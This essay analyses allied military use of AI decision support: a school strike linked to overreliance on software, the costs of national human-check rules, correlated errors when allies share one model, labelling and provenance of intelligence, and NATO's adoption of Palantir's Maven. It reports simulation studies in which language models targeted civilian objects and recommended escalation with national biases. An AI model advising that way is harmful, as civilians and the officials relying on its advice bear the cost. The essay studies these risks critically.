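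In early accounts, such as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blamed people working from outdated information rather than the software. By September, officials were including overreliance on AI among the causes. Both accounts may be right, because trusting a program to catch old data when it was not doing so is a human error. Just Security mentions later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If that is correct, someone rightly doubted the intelligence, but the process allowed commanders to proceed anyway.

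Allies deciding whether to match American practice can draw different lessons from the missing 2019 note and the misplaced trust in Maven. The note supports Vandier and Lynch, since the people planning the attack did not see existing information that could have saved the school. If that can happen inside one country's armed forces, it can certainly happen among those of 32. The trust in Maven is a reason to keep a human check. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September went further and warned that human approval alone may not ensure control when AI shortens the time to intervene.

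The strike also shows that some checks add little protection. Reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, so an extra signature from someone reading the same database would probably have changed nothing. Requiring reviewers to look at a recent picture from a separate source might have changed the outcome. An ally that defends its human check should be able to explain what the person would see that the software did not. If it can't, its partners can fairly complain about the delay.

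One strike cannot show whether AI makes war safer for civilians. That would require error rates for comparable campaigns with and without AI, and no such figures are public. The number of attacks also matters. Planners who choose 100 targets a day with a 2% error rate make two mistakes a day. If software halves that rate but lets them choose 1,000 targets a day, they make ten. A faster campaign might end sooner and so save lives, but better information does not guarantee less harm if commanders use the time saved to attack more targets.

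### Limits that cost time and limits that don't

The case for loosening is really several complaints, and each applies to different limits.

| National limit | Delay to a joint decision | Delay to adopting software | What partners gain if the ally loosens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second source before acting on a warning | Yes, if nothing else takes longer | None | An earlier answer, with less protection from old or false data |
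| Test before use | None once the ally has finished testing | Months, perhaps more | Earlier use, with less knowledge of the software's errors |
| Bar on one supplier | None if a substitute works with allied systems | Possibly long | A common tool sooner |
| Label showing that AI helped | Very little | Very little | Almost nothing, and they lose useful information |
| Restriction on releasing intelligence | Often | Yes, if the software needs the data | More information, with a greater risk of leaks |

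The delay caused by the second-source rule matters more when the process around it is shorter. A ninety-minute check is about 2% of a 72-hour air planning cycle. If AI cut the cycle to 12 hours, the same check would take up 12.5% of it, assuming no other work could continue during the check. Allies that accept the case for speed could loosen the rule for air defence, where crews could never wait that long, and keep it for warnings that might lead to mobilisation.

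The argument about deterrence applies best to tests and bans on suppliers, which affect how soon an ally can use new tools, but much of the delay may come from other rules. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle to extending AI support within the American forces was access to data, much of it in slides and spreadsheets held by individual units. Allies also have different national rules on cloud computing. RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) reports that there is little agreement within NATO on what counts as a "sovereign" cloud, and that the differences delay purchases and complicate interoperability. A government could remove many of these obstacles without letting anyone use an untested model.

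DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry body whose members would benefit from less paperwork, proposes that European Union and NATO states recognise one another's accredited systems where they can demonstrate comparable protection. Its study concerns the security of sensitive data, but allies could extend the idea to tests of AI advice. If Norway had tested a model on warnings of attack, Denmark could accept the results and test only what differed in its own use. Denmark would still require a test but would avoid paying to repeat most of it. The two states would first have to establish that they want the same things from the model.

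The case for loosening limits barely applies to labels that show how an assessment was made. Anyone who wants faster decisions has good reason to keep these labels, because they help readers decide more quickly whether to trust the assessment. Omitting a label would save the author a few seconds, but the reader might then spend an hour making enquiries.

The remaining checks do slow joint decisions when time matters. An ally that wants to keep one could promise its partners a time limit, for example that its analysts will clear any warning of attack within twenty minutes, day or night. Exercises would show whether it could keep the promise. If it repeatedly took an hour, its partners would have good reason to ask it to hire more analysts or loosen the rule.

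## Whether a national limit holds when allies' intelligence is shaped by AI

A national limit on AI advice governs how people at home produce intelligence, but it usually has no effect on how people abroad produce it. Much of what a small ally knows about a crisis comes from other states, whose analysts follow their own rules. The ally can promise to check any warning of attack within twenty minutes, but its analysts first have to know which warnings need the check.

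### How forbidden advice arrives anyway

Suppose one NATO country forbids its analysts from letting a language model judge an enemy's intentions, and a second has no such rule. The second country's model drafts a warning of attack, an analyst there signs it, and the first country's minister reads it in a NATO report. Nobody has broken the first country's rule, because none of its own staff used the model.

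NATO collects some intelligence itself, with radar aircraft and surveillance drones, but depends on its members for most of it. The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, share more directly. The partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement in which Britain and the United States promised to share all their signals intelligence except what either asked to exclude. Because a partner might need to know how the other had reached a result, they also agreed to exchange information about their methods, although either could withhold it if its special interests required.

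Software can also shape intelligence before anyone writes a report. If a partner's program picks 200 of 50,000 intercepts for translation, an analyst in the restrictive ally can read all 200 in full, and so obey a rule that requires a person to read the originals, without seeing any of the intercepts the program left out.

Whether the limit has failed depends on its purpose. A government that restricts AI to keep secret data away from a company can read a partner's AI-assisted reports without undermining that goal. But if it wanted to stop ministers from going to war because of a machine's mistake, a rule that covers only domestic analysts still lets such a mistake easily reach ministers through a partner's reports.

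### Germany and Maven's outputs

In the nearest public case, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German armed forces' cyber command, told the business newspaper Handelsblatt in April 2026 that he did not see a contract with Palantir happening at the moment. *Germany’s military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt* (Burger, 2026) reports that he was interested in the software's functions but found it "simply inconceivable" for now to let industry staff into the national database. Palantir replied that customers can install and run the software without Palantir staff on site, according to osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir, Pivots to Domestic and European Tech*.

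Digital Today, a South Korean technology site, reported that Germany already uses analysis that NATO and some member states produce with Maven. *German military rejects Palantir partnership over data sovereignty concerns*, published by the Turkish outlet Harici, makes the same claim. The two reports probably share a source, because Digital Today credits the news site Cryptopolitan, and both articles cite the same Stanford research and the same American diplomatic cable. Burger's report of the interview does not mention Maven's outputs. The claim is still plausible, because German officers serve throughout NATO's command structure, and NATO commands and several allies are deploying Maven, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). On-the-record confirmation from a German official would be much stronger evidence than more articles.

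If the claim is right, Germany is being consistent. Daum objected to outsiders having access to German data, and Palantir gains no such access when Germany reads a NATO report. He doesn't object to AI advice as such. The German military was evaluating 30 AI tools by September, and Daum hopes for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027. Germany can therefore keep its limit while regularly receiving Maven's outputs, but the case is little evidence of whether a limit on letting AI make the judgement would hold. It is hard to find a public example of an ally with that kind of limit learning that it had received advice the limit forbids, and an ally would have trouble finding out if such advice weren't labelled.

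### Three reports and one model

A minister who reads three reports of an impending attack will be more worried than one who reads a single report, and is right to be if the three are independent. If the initial chance that an attack is being prepared is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. If each report is four times as likely to appear when an attack is being prepared as when it is not, each multiplies the odds by four. Three independent reports multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which makes the odds 64 to 9 and the probability 64 ÷ 73, or about 88%.

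Now suppose that all three repeat the output of one model. Three governments have signed them, but the second and third add no evidence. The odds rise only to 4 to 9, a probability of 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%. A minister who would mobilise troops at 50% would do so in the first case but not in this one, even though the papers might be identical.

The minister usually will not know which case applies. To see how that doubt affects the figure, suppose a source warns 80% of the time when an attack is being prepared and 20% of the time when it is not, so the ratio is still four.

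| What the minister believes about the three reports | Chance that an attack is being prepared |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 88% |
| There is a 10% chance that all three repeat one model | 69% |
| There is a 50% chance that all three repeat one model | 41% |
| All three repeat one model | 31% |

Even a small suspicion that three reports copy one source removes much of the confidence their agreement gives. If each source gives a false alarm in 20% of quiet periods, three independent sources all do so together in only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), whereas three copies of one source do so in 20%. If all three reports warn of an attack when nothing is happening, copying is a much more likely explanation than independent errors.

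The same problem affects reports that no attack is coming. If three independent sources each look for signs of an attack and find none, the chance of an attack falls from 10% to about 0.2%. If all three rely on one model, it falls only to 2.7%, so a minister who treated them as independent would underestimate the chance by a factor of about 16. That error may be worse, because officials don't meet to discuss an attack that no one has predicted.

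Intelligence services knew long before AI that several reports can come from one source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies judged that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the agencies had relied almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, known as Curveball, who had invented his story. AI makes the problem harder to spot because allies may share no human source. Their analysts might work from different images and intercepts but use the same model, which makes the same mistake with each set of evidence.

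Allies that share a platform may also use the same model. Maven was already in use in nine NATO countries in spring 2025, according to Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, and American commands worldwide were using it heavily, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). NATO's own version includes large language models, as heise online's *Palantir* reports. But two headquarters can run different models on the same platform, or the same model on different data. Their reports are then partly independent, and the right figure lies somewhere between 31% and 88%. Repetition is also a risk inside NATO's system. It processes situation reports, among other material, according to The Decoder's *Project Maven reaches Europe*, so its software may summarise a member's report that another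 model drafted.

In Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI*, Major General Lynch, the NATO intelligence official, worries about two allies whose models, trained on different images and with different labels, send a commander conflicting reports. He expects the next three years to determine whether NATO can agree on standards to deal with this. Conflicting reports are a nuisance for the commander, but they at least prompt someone to ask how each state reached its answer, whereas reports that agree because they share a model do not.

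### Which model it was

Readers of a report labelled "AI-assisted" would still not know how the model used tends to handle military scenarios, and models differ considerably in this. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models played the states involved and chose their military actions. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, none of them adapted for military use. All three at some point targeted civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, but LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini's 0.90. Tolerance for harm also grew as the crises went on, with the average score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

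Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) found similar variation in advice when they tested seven models on the 400 expert-written scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. If an allied staff asked a model what Moscow would do and then what London should do, it might predict milder action by Moscow than it recommended for London, with no military reason for the difference.

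All these models are old, and an armed force would adapt and test a model before relying on it. Drinkall acknowledges this and does not claim to predict how military versions behave. The experiments also measured which actions models chose, not their judgments about whether an attack was coming. They are good evidence that models can differ in ways that matter to a reader, but they reveal little about any system that allies use today.

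They are even less informative about whether two models make independent mistakes. Models with different average behaviour may still share a blind spot, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text. Buying from different suppliers may therefore not be enough to give allies separate sources.

Knowing which model is behind a report would also let a reader weigh that report properly. If tests showed that the model gives false alarms in 40% of quiet periods rather than 20%, its warning would be only twice as likely when an attack was being prepared as when none was. The warning would then raise the 10% chance of an attack to 18% instead of 31%.

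### What labels could carry

Allies already mark intelligence in several ways. Britain's defence staff must label material that AI helped to make. Intelligence Community Directive 206, issued in 2007, requires American agencies to cite the sources behind finished analysis. NATO's intelligence staff grade a report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content.

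That grading system predates AI, and a shared model could easily undermine it. NATO staff reserve the best number for information that a different source has confirmed. If two allies' reports rest on the same model's output, an officer who does not know this may give the second report the best number because it seems to confirm the first. NATO apparently has no alliance-wide mark for the method behind a report. Lynch warns, among other things, that the alliance has a principle of traceability but no agreed rules on how members should document their models and attribute what they produce.

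A useful label would state what the software did, since translating an intercept is very different from judging an enemy's intentions. It would also name the model and its version, and record whether a person had read the original material. The label also has to be carried into summaries, because an official who condenses four reports into a page for the minister will cut the labels first.

States that want to keep their models secret could still do some of this by giving each model output a random serial number, which analysts would copy into any report that relied on it. A minister's staff who found the same number on three reports would know to count them once, without learning anything about the model. NATO does not appear to use such a scheme. Separate runs of the same model would have different numbers, so the scheme would not link them, even though they might well make the same mistake.

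### Who controls a shared report

Originator control, a long-standing allied practice, lets whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decide who may see it and how they may use it. American agencies mark some reports ORCON, which means a recipient needs the originator's consent before passing a report on or copying its contents into another product. Without such a rule, states would share far less, because any partner's carelessness could expose a source.

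An ally that restricts AI can apply its limit to a partner when it supplies the intelligence. It could share intercepts on condition that nobody runs them through a language model. There seems to be no public example of this, and the ally would struggle to check whether the partner complied. A partner whose whole process now relies on software might also decline the intercepts.

The same rule works against the restrictive ally when it is the reader. The originator can refuse to say whether a model wrote the key judgement, on the ground that its AI capabilities are secret, and the reader has no right to insist. Germany's foreign intelligence service controlled access to Curveball and for years did not let the Americans interview him, so they received his claims without being able to judge him for themselves. An ally that receives a model's claims without access to the model is in much the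 same position.

Britain has already changed its law to protect originator control. Binyam Mohamed, a British resident held by the United States at Guantánamo Bay, went to court for documents about his treatment. The government opposed publishing seven paragraphs that summarised American reports of it, arguing that the United States might share less intelligence if British judges released its secrets. The Court of Appeal ordered publication in 2010. In 2013, after the government argued that intelligence partners needed reassurance, Parliament passed the Justice and Security Act, which stops courts from ordering the disclosure of sensitive intelligence in cases of this type. Britain thus gave up some domestic scrutiny for the sake of intelligence sharing, and a parliament that asked which allied reports an AI model had written could expect to hear the same argument.

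Each ally could instead do its own analysis. In the example above, an ally holding three copies of one model's warning should put the chance of attack at 31%. If its own analysts then examine separate evidence and also find signs of an attack, the figure rises to 64%. If they find none, it falls back to 10%. This one extra opinion changes the estimate more than the two extra copies did, as long as the analysts have evidence of their own. Rereading the partner's intercepts would not be enough if software had chosen them.

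Separate analysis costs money that small allies may not have, and it can be wrong. In the weeks before February 2022, American and British intelligence warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. French intelligence, which had the means to form its own view, thought an invasion unlikely because Russia stood to lose so much. When a government's own analysts disagree with its allies, it should weigh their view as evidence rather than let it automatically override the allies' assessments.

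### When sharing becomes complicity

International law gives a restrictive ally a reason to care how its partners use the intelligence it supplies. The main rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for aiding or assisting another state's internationally wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. The International Court of Justice treats the rule as customary law, so it binds states even without a treaty.

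Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* applies the rule to intelligence about boats that the United States might attack. Sharing a boat's location can count as assistance because it can plainly contribute to a strike. Knowledge is harder to establish, but the article argues that after 20 announced strikes, with more promised, no state supplying such information could claim not to know. Human rights law may set a less demanding standard, making a state responsible if it knowingly risks contributing to an unlawful killing, but the law on this is unsettled. The commission's commentary on Article 16 supports a stricter one, that the assisting state must intend to facilitate the wrongful act. Governments can therefore disagree in good faith about how much they need to know before they must stop sharing intelligence.

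Article 16 has a limited reach over AI advice. Using a language model to assess intelligence is not an internationally wrongful act, even if it would break the restrictive ally's own policy. Receiving a report does not count as assistance either, although the ally remains responsible for what it does after reading it. The rule matters when the restrictive ally supplies the intelligence. Suppose it provides telephone locations, a partner's software uses them to propose a house as a target, and the partner unlawfully kills the family inside. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reports of Israeli practice that systems described as mere aids increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. In such a case, the ally's data may have contributed a good deal to the strike.

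An ally that knows only the software's error rate probably lacks the knowledge Article 16 requires. If the software makes mistakes in 2% of cases and the partner strikes 1,000 targets, the ally can expect about 20 mistaken strikes, but it cannot tell in advance which they will be, and an honest mistake is not always a breach of the law. The ally's legal position is weaker if it learns that the partner's commanders bypass warnings about outdated intelligence, as some reporting on the Minab school strike alleged, and keeps supplying the same kind of data.

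The law also gives allies a reason not to ask how a partner's targeting software works. An ally that asks may learn enough to become legally responsible, while one that does not can say it did not know. Lawyers debate how far deliberate ignorance protects a state, and a careful government would not want to test it, but a cautious official could easily decide not to ask.

### Whether states really withhold intelligence

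Governments sometimes limit intelligence sharing on principle, and Britain's rules on detainees are among the most developed examples. The Cabinet Office published the current version, known as the Principles, in 2019. It covers giving and receiving intelligence. If British officials want to send a partner questions for a prisoner but see a real risk that the partner will torture him, the presumption is that they will not go ahead, and any exception must go to ministers. An independent commissioner reviews compliance.

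Britain's rules on incoming intelligence are the closest existing precedent for handling AI advice from allies. If British officials receive a report they did not request and suspect it was obtained through mistreatment, they must inform senior staff, who involve ministers. Ministers must then consider whether continuing to accept such reports might encourage the partner's methods. An ally could adopt the same procedure, without its partner's permission, for assessments it suspects an AI model wrote.

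Britain does not rule out using intelligence obtained by torture. In 2005 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that courts may not admit evidence that foreign officials obtained by torture, but several of the judges accepted that ministers could still act on such information to protect the public. Few governments would ignore a warning of a bomb because of how a partner got it, or a warning of invasion because an AI model drafted it.

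Britain had a poor record before it adopted these rules. In 2018, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported on the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It found 232 cases in which British personnel continued to supply questions or intelligence to partners after they knew or suspected mistreatment, and 198 cases in which they received intelligence from detainees they knew or suspected had been mistreated. Throughout this period, Britain forbade its own officials to torture. That ban did little to limit what Britain exchanged with its partners until the government wrote separate rules for sharing intelligence, which it did only after years of scandal and litigation.

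The reported British pause of 2025 is a more recent test. Britain had for years helped the US Coast Guard find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, so that crews could board them and make arrests. In September 2025 American forces began destroying such boats, and the strikes had killed 76 people by November. That month, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian republished a CNN report as *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*. It cited sources who said that Britain had stopped sharing this intelligence more than a month earlier because officials considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit.

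Neither government has confirmed the pause. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false without explaining why, according to Just Security. The Pentagon told CNN that it does not discuss intelligence matters. GB News' *UK stops sharing key intelligence with Donald Trump's administration* reported a similar answer from Downing Street, but Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* noted that Downing Street did not deny the story. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, wrote to the director of national intelligence to ask whether reports of British, Dutch and Colombian limits were accurate. The evidence for the British pause therefore comes from one outlet's anonymous sources, and the many articles that repeat the story add little to it.

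On-the-record statements provide more support for the Dutch and Canadian cases. The head of Dutch military intelligence said publicly that "sometimes we don't share things anymore", and his civilian counterpart spoke of being alert to politicised intelligence and human rights violations. Canada set a condition on use instead of pausing. It kept working with the Coast Guard but told the United States that it did not want its intelligence used to help target boats for deadly strikes, according to CNN's sources. A Canadian defence spokesperson publicly described the country's operation as separate and distinct from the strikes. According to Just Security, diplomatic assurances would probably not remove the legal risk in such cases, because a supplier that knows what its partner is doing cannot easily claim ignorance afterwards.

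A pause in sharing can also leave much of a relationship intact. Overton's *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes* (2026) cites defence ministry records showing that British personnel were aboard US Navy vessels in the Caribbean during the strikes. Their presence does not show that they took part in any strike or that Britain had resumed sharing. Britain seems to have set a similarly narrow limit over Iran. International Business Times UK's *Burnham Approves Continued US Use of British Bases for Some Defensive Strikes* (2026) cites reports that the prime minister would let American forces use British bases for some defensive strikes. An alliance can probably accommodate narrow conditions like these more easily than a general refusal.

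There is no public sign that Washington cut Britain, Canada or the Netherlands out of intelligence sharing after they withheld intelligence from it, which counts against the strongest predictions of levelling down. But the United States values the intelligence all three supply, and a smaller ally might be less confident of keeping its access. Withholding one's own intelligence also differs from refusing to read partners' AI-assisted reports, which would deprive the ally itself of information.

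In past cases, governments withheld or refused intelligence over torture or killing, and the partner's conduct was largely public. A disagreement over whether an analyst checked a model's summary involves neither abuse of that kind nor largely public conduct. No government is publicly known to have withheld or refused intelligence because of the AI used to produce it. An ally that objects to the method is more likely to succeed by asking its partner to label the use of AI in exchange for the intelligence the ally supplies.

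## Whether a shared American platform brings American rules with it

NATO has put an American decision support system into its headquarters, where officers from both restrictive and permissive allies use it. If the software makes American practice the easiest to follow, restrictive allies could drift towards it even if no partner presses them to. How likely that is depends on who controls the software's settings, and much of that information is not public.

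### What NATO bought

MSS NATO is the alliance's version of the Maven software that American forces use for intelligence and targeting. Rozouvan reports that it connects command and communications systems that could not easily exchange data before. TNW's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* lists the system's main uses as targeting, operational planning and keeping commanders aware of the situation.

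Lieutenant Colonel Amanda Gustave, chief data officer at NATO's operational headquarters, described the system's structure in conference slides (Gustave, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*). According to the slides, the system draws data from member states, NATO's own forces and open sources. An "ontology" defines what the data describe, such as units and equipment, and how those things relate to one another. Staff work in applications built on this, including a common picture of the operation.

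One of her examples shows how such a system goes from reading reports to advising staff. Analysts take too long to read every intelligence report and work out the enemy's order of battle, meaning its units and how they fit together. The software picks out people, places and things from the reports, suggests how they are related, and joins them into a network. Staff use this network to build the order of battle, which they then use in wargames and simulations. If the software misses a link between two units, an analyst who starts from the network has little reason to look for it.

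NATO bought Maven from Palantir without inviting rival bids, and the purchase took about six months, one of the quickest in the alliance's history. A representative of the operational headquarters told Rozouvan that Maven had already proved itself in several member states. That is a sensible reason to choose it, but a competition would have let NATO compare how different products handle human checks and records.

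The software first appeared in a NATO exercise in May 2025. On 22 June 2026 it reached full technical operational capability, meaning it met all of the operational command's requirements. It has full security accreditation, so staff can use it on NATO's classified network for real missions as well as exercises. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre expects it to spread to all the command's subordinate headquarters.

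That accreditation was fast. CSET reports that NATO gave initial approval after six months and full approval after a year, whereas the process can take 18 months on American networks. The comparison slightly favors NATO, because 18 months is how long American accreditation can take, not necessarily the usual time. Even so, NATO does not seem to have been slower than the United States, despite having 32 members.

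### Six ways software could carry rules

A Danish analyst does not come under American policy just by using an American program. American practice could still affect her work through the program's default settings, permissions, AI models, updates and logs, or through the way instructors teach her to use it. Different people control each of these.

People often leave default settings unchanged. Far more employees save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically, for example, even though they can opt out. Suppose a headquarters has 60 applications, each with an optional step in which a person confirms the AI's finding against a second source, and staff change the original setting in 30% of them. Under the same rules, 18 applications end up with the step switched on if it starts off, and 42 if it starts on.

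Palantir presumably chose many of the original settings with its largest customer, the American military, in mind. NATO can change at least some of what its staff see, since Gustave's slides describe custom applications that take days or weeks to build. But NATO does not appear to have published its default settings. The platform permits a high degree of automation. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that a person can approve a target and leave the system to connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. This does not establish how NATO has set up the software.

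Smaller design choices matter too. According to CSIS, users in American demonstrations of Maven compare the aircraft or weapons available for a strike by factors such as time, distance and fuel. Unless the screen also showed national caveats, a busy officer would have to remember them.

The evidence about permissions is better. MSS NATO controls access by the user's identity and by the data's classification and other attributes, with separate permissions for users and for items of data. NATO apparently administers these controls. An ally with stricter rules could ask for its officers' accounts to exclude the language-model tools. That would restrict only those officers, and they would still read what colleagues had produced with the tools.

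NATO's choice of models is the clearest sign that allies can use the American platform without following American practice. The American version of Maven relied on Anthropic's Claude until 2026, whereas Gustave lists Mistral Small, from a French company, and Meta's Llama as the models in NATO's version. Both companies have released models in these families that customers can download and run themselves. If NATO uses such copies, neither company can switch them off remotely.

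The system supports any AI model, according to the Joint Warfare Centre, but adding one to a classified network takes work. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying the Pentagon had depended on a single AI company on its classified networks and could not simply switch on a few others. NATO does not seem to have said who approves its models or what tests they passed. An older Llama model chose the most strikes on civilian objects in Drinkall's simulated crises. NATO's version may behave quite differently, but a member state would need test results to know.

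Updates are awkward for any ally that requires testing before use. Suppose the supplier issues a new version every six weeks and the ally needs four weeks to test it. If the ally runs its own copy, it can keep the old version until it finishes testing the new one. On a shared system, everyone gets the new version on the same day, so the ally's officers would spend four weeks in every six using a version their country had not finished testing.

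The contract is not public, so it is unclear whether NATO, Palantir or both control the timing. Washington may also have some control, because Memorandum 11 is meant to prevent companies from making material changes, without government approval, to systems that American forces depend on. If NATO wanted to change code that both versions share, Palantir might need American approval, but the memorandum does not address that case.

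Logs could help a restrictive ally more than any other feature. Gustave's slides include a data lineage tool, which usually means software that traces where data came from and what happened to them. This would help NATO meet its principle of traceability. But to enforce a human check, an ally would also need a record of whether anyone opened the original source, and the right to read that record. NATO has not made clear whether its members have either.

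The supplier's involvement is easiest to see in training. In August 2025 more than 100 people attended a course in Norway, with one version for general users and another for developers. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) reports that Palantir's developers also helped staff prepare incidents for a large exercise that autumn. Colonel David of Task Force Maven promised that the software would make NATO "better and faster". None of this shows what the instructors taught about checking sources. Depending on its quality, a course could make officers more sceptical of the software or teach them to accept whatever appears first.

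The software now also helps run exercises. In Steadfast Deterrence 2026, it automated parts of the script and the opposing forces' responses. If the same model also advised the staff, it would be predicting an enemy whose moves it had helped write, and its advice might look better in the exercise than it would in a war. NATO has not said that it uses one model for both jobs, but allies should want to know whether it does before they treat a successful exercise as a test of the software.

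### Poland buys Maven, and others look elsewhere

On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year contract, worth about $300 million, to use Maven. Świerczyński (2026), in *Czar czy czort?*, writes that the Polish armed forces had studied the system for three years and decided they needed it. He thinks a Polish-built system could not have caught up with Maven within a few years.

The Polish version, code-named Saturn, will combine data from drones, satellites and radar, detect and classify objects, and help to identify targets. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026) cites a military magazine's report that the evaluation also covered how well the product would work with NATO's commands. NATO's purchase in 2025 therefore probably made Maven more attractive to Poland in 2026. This is good evidence that a shared platform can lead allies to choose the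 same supplier, but that choice does not by itself commit them to the same rules.

Poland seems to have kept a good deal of control. In a statement quoted by Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*, the defence ministry says that the software will run on the military's own closed infrastructure, and that Palantir will have no remote access and no access to the data or encryption keys. Polish forces will decide who sees what. A national copy on these terms differs from NATO's shared system in ways that matter to a restrictive ally:

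| Feature | NATO's shared system | Poland's national copy |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | NATO can change at least some; its choices are not public | Not public |
| Permissions | NATO apparently administers them | Polish armed forces |
| Models | Mistral Small and Llama; who approves them is not public | Not public |
| Updates | Not public | Probably Poland, since Palantir has no remote access |
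| Logs | A tool traces data; members' right to read the records is unclear | Probably Poland, on its own infrastructure |
| Training | NATO instructors, with Palantir engineers involved | Not public |

A government that controls a system may still not impose strict checks on it. Before the signing, protesters in Warsaw demanded an independent public audit of the risks and a parliamentary debate. Poland's security services examined the product, according to Rzeczpospolita, but the public can learn little from a confidential security check about how officers will use the software's advice.

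Britain has also stayed with Palantir. A UK Ministry of Defence procurement notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), describes a follow-on contract for software that supports "live operational decision making". Desmarais, in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor*, puts the deal at £240 million over three years and quotes a description of the software as interoperable with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies.

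Germany plans to deploy a military data platform in 2027, and its shortlist does not include Palantir, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the candidates would not match Palantir's capabilities but should achieve about 80% of what Germany needs within a year. The article also reports that the Dutch want a European replacement for Palantir within two years. The Dutch arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, expects to need a combination of suppliers. The Dutch have used Palantir since 2010, but only on a small scale, so the change should be easier for them than for a military that depends on the software every day.

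Desmarais reports that Denmark signed a seven-year deal covering Maven and Foundry, another Palantir product, but is now looking for local replacements. She gives no date for a switch, so Denmark may keep using the American platform for years after deciding it would prefer another.

France's alternative is Arcadia, an AI command system its forces are already testing. The deputy head of the French procurement agency told Reuters that Arcadia would include several suppliers, that the agency hoped to award some contracts by the end of 2026, and that a field version should be ready by mid-2027.

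In July 2026 President Macron and Chancellor Merz agreed to examine a "European sovereign digital backbone", according to TNW's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. Their declaration named Arcadia but added "comparable German solutions". Internal German notes that Politico saw in September help explain the addition. They say that Arcadia's data and technology come only from French defence companies, naming Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. German officials feared replacing dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. The notes also say that work on Arcadia must not undermine Germany's own platform, but that the two will need to share information.

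Berlin's worry is reasonable, because a German officer on a French platform would still be using someone else's default settings and waiting for their updates. The European Commission also refused to recognise Arcadia as a shared European project, although TNW reports that France may apply again once the project is more mature.

### What the critics object to

Most of the stated objections behind the search for European software concern the supplier and control of data, rather than stricter limits on AI advice. Germany wants control over its data. The Dutch government wants to be able to operate independently of Palantir, while the member of parliament who questioned Boswijk objected to the company's ideology. None of them objected to the software recommending what a commander should do.

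The alternatives to Maven have similar functions. Helsing, a German company, announced its Clarity intelligence software in November 2026. Reuters places it in a market for systems that sort data, identify threats and recommend actions, including attacks. Catherine Vautrin, the French armed forces minister, has described Arcadia as an interoperable alternative to Maven. An ally could switch from Maven to either system and have no more human checks than before.

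A European platform could still make it easier to build in stricter limits. A government that commissions new software can require a label on every AI-generated item, or a log that its allies may inspect. Poland could try to negotiate the same features with Palantir, but a supplier with a finished product has less reason to redesign it for one customer. Where the company is based matters less than whether the buyer asks for these features.

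Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology (Oren, 2026, *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*). Karp has a commercial interest, but his complaint raises a fair question about safety, because a new platform may make more mistakes than one that armies have used for years. If Germany gets 80% of what it needs within a year, it matters what the missing 20% includes. If the platform lacked good source tracing, for example, Germany would control its data but have a weaker basis for judging the platform's advice.

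The available record also suggests that buying American software does not in itself commit an ally to American policy. Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Spain have all had Palantir contracts, and all four endorsed the A Coruña text on military AI after the United States declined to. Poland had not endorsed it by July, but it bought Maven months later, so the purchase cannot explain why. Britain also has an unusually detailed public directive on defence AI. But endorsements and directives do not show how officers work in practice, and officers' habits could still change slowly despite these commitments.

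### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

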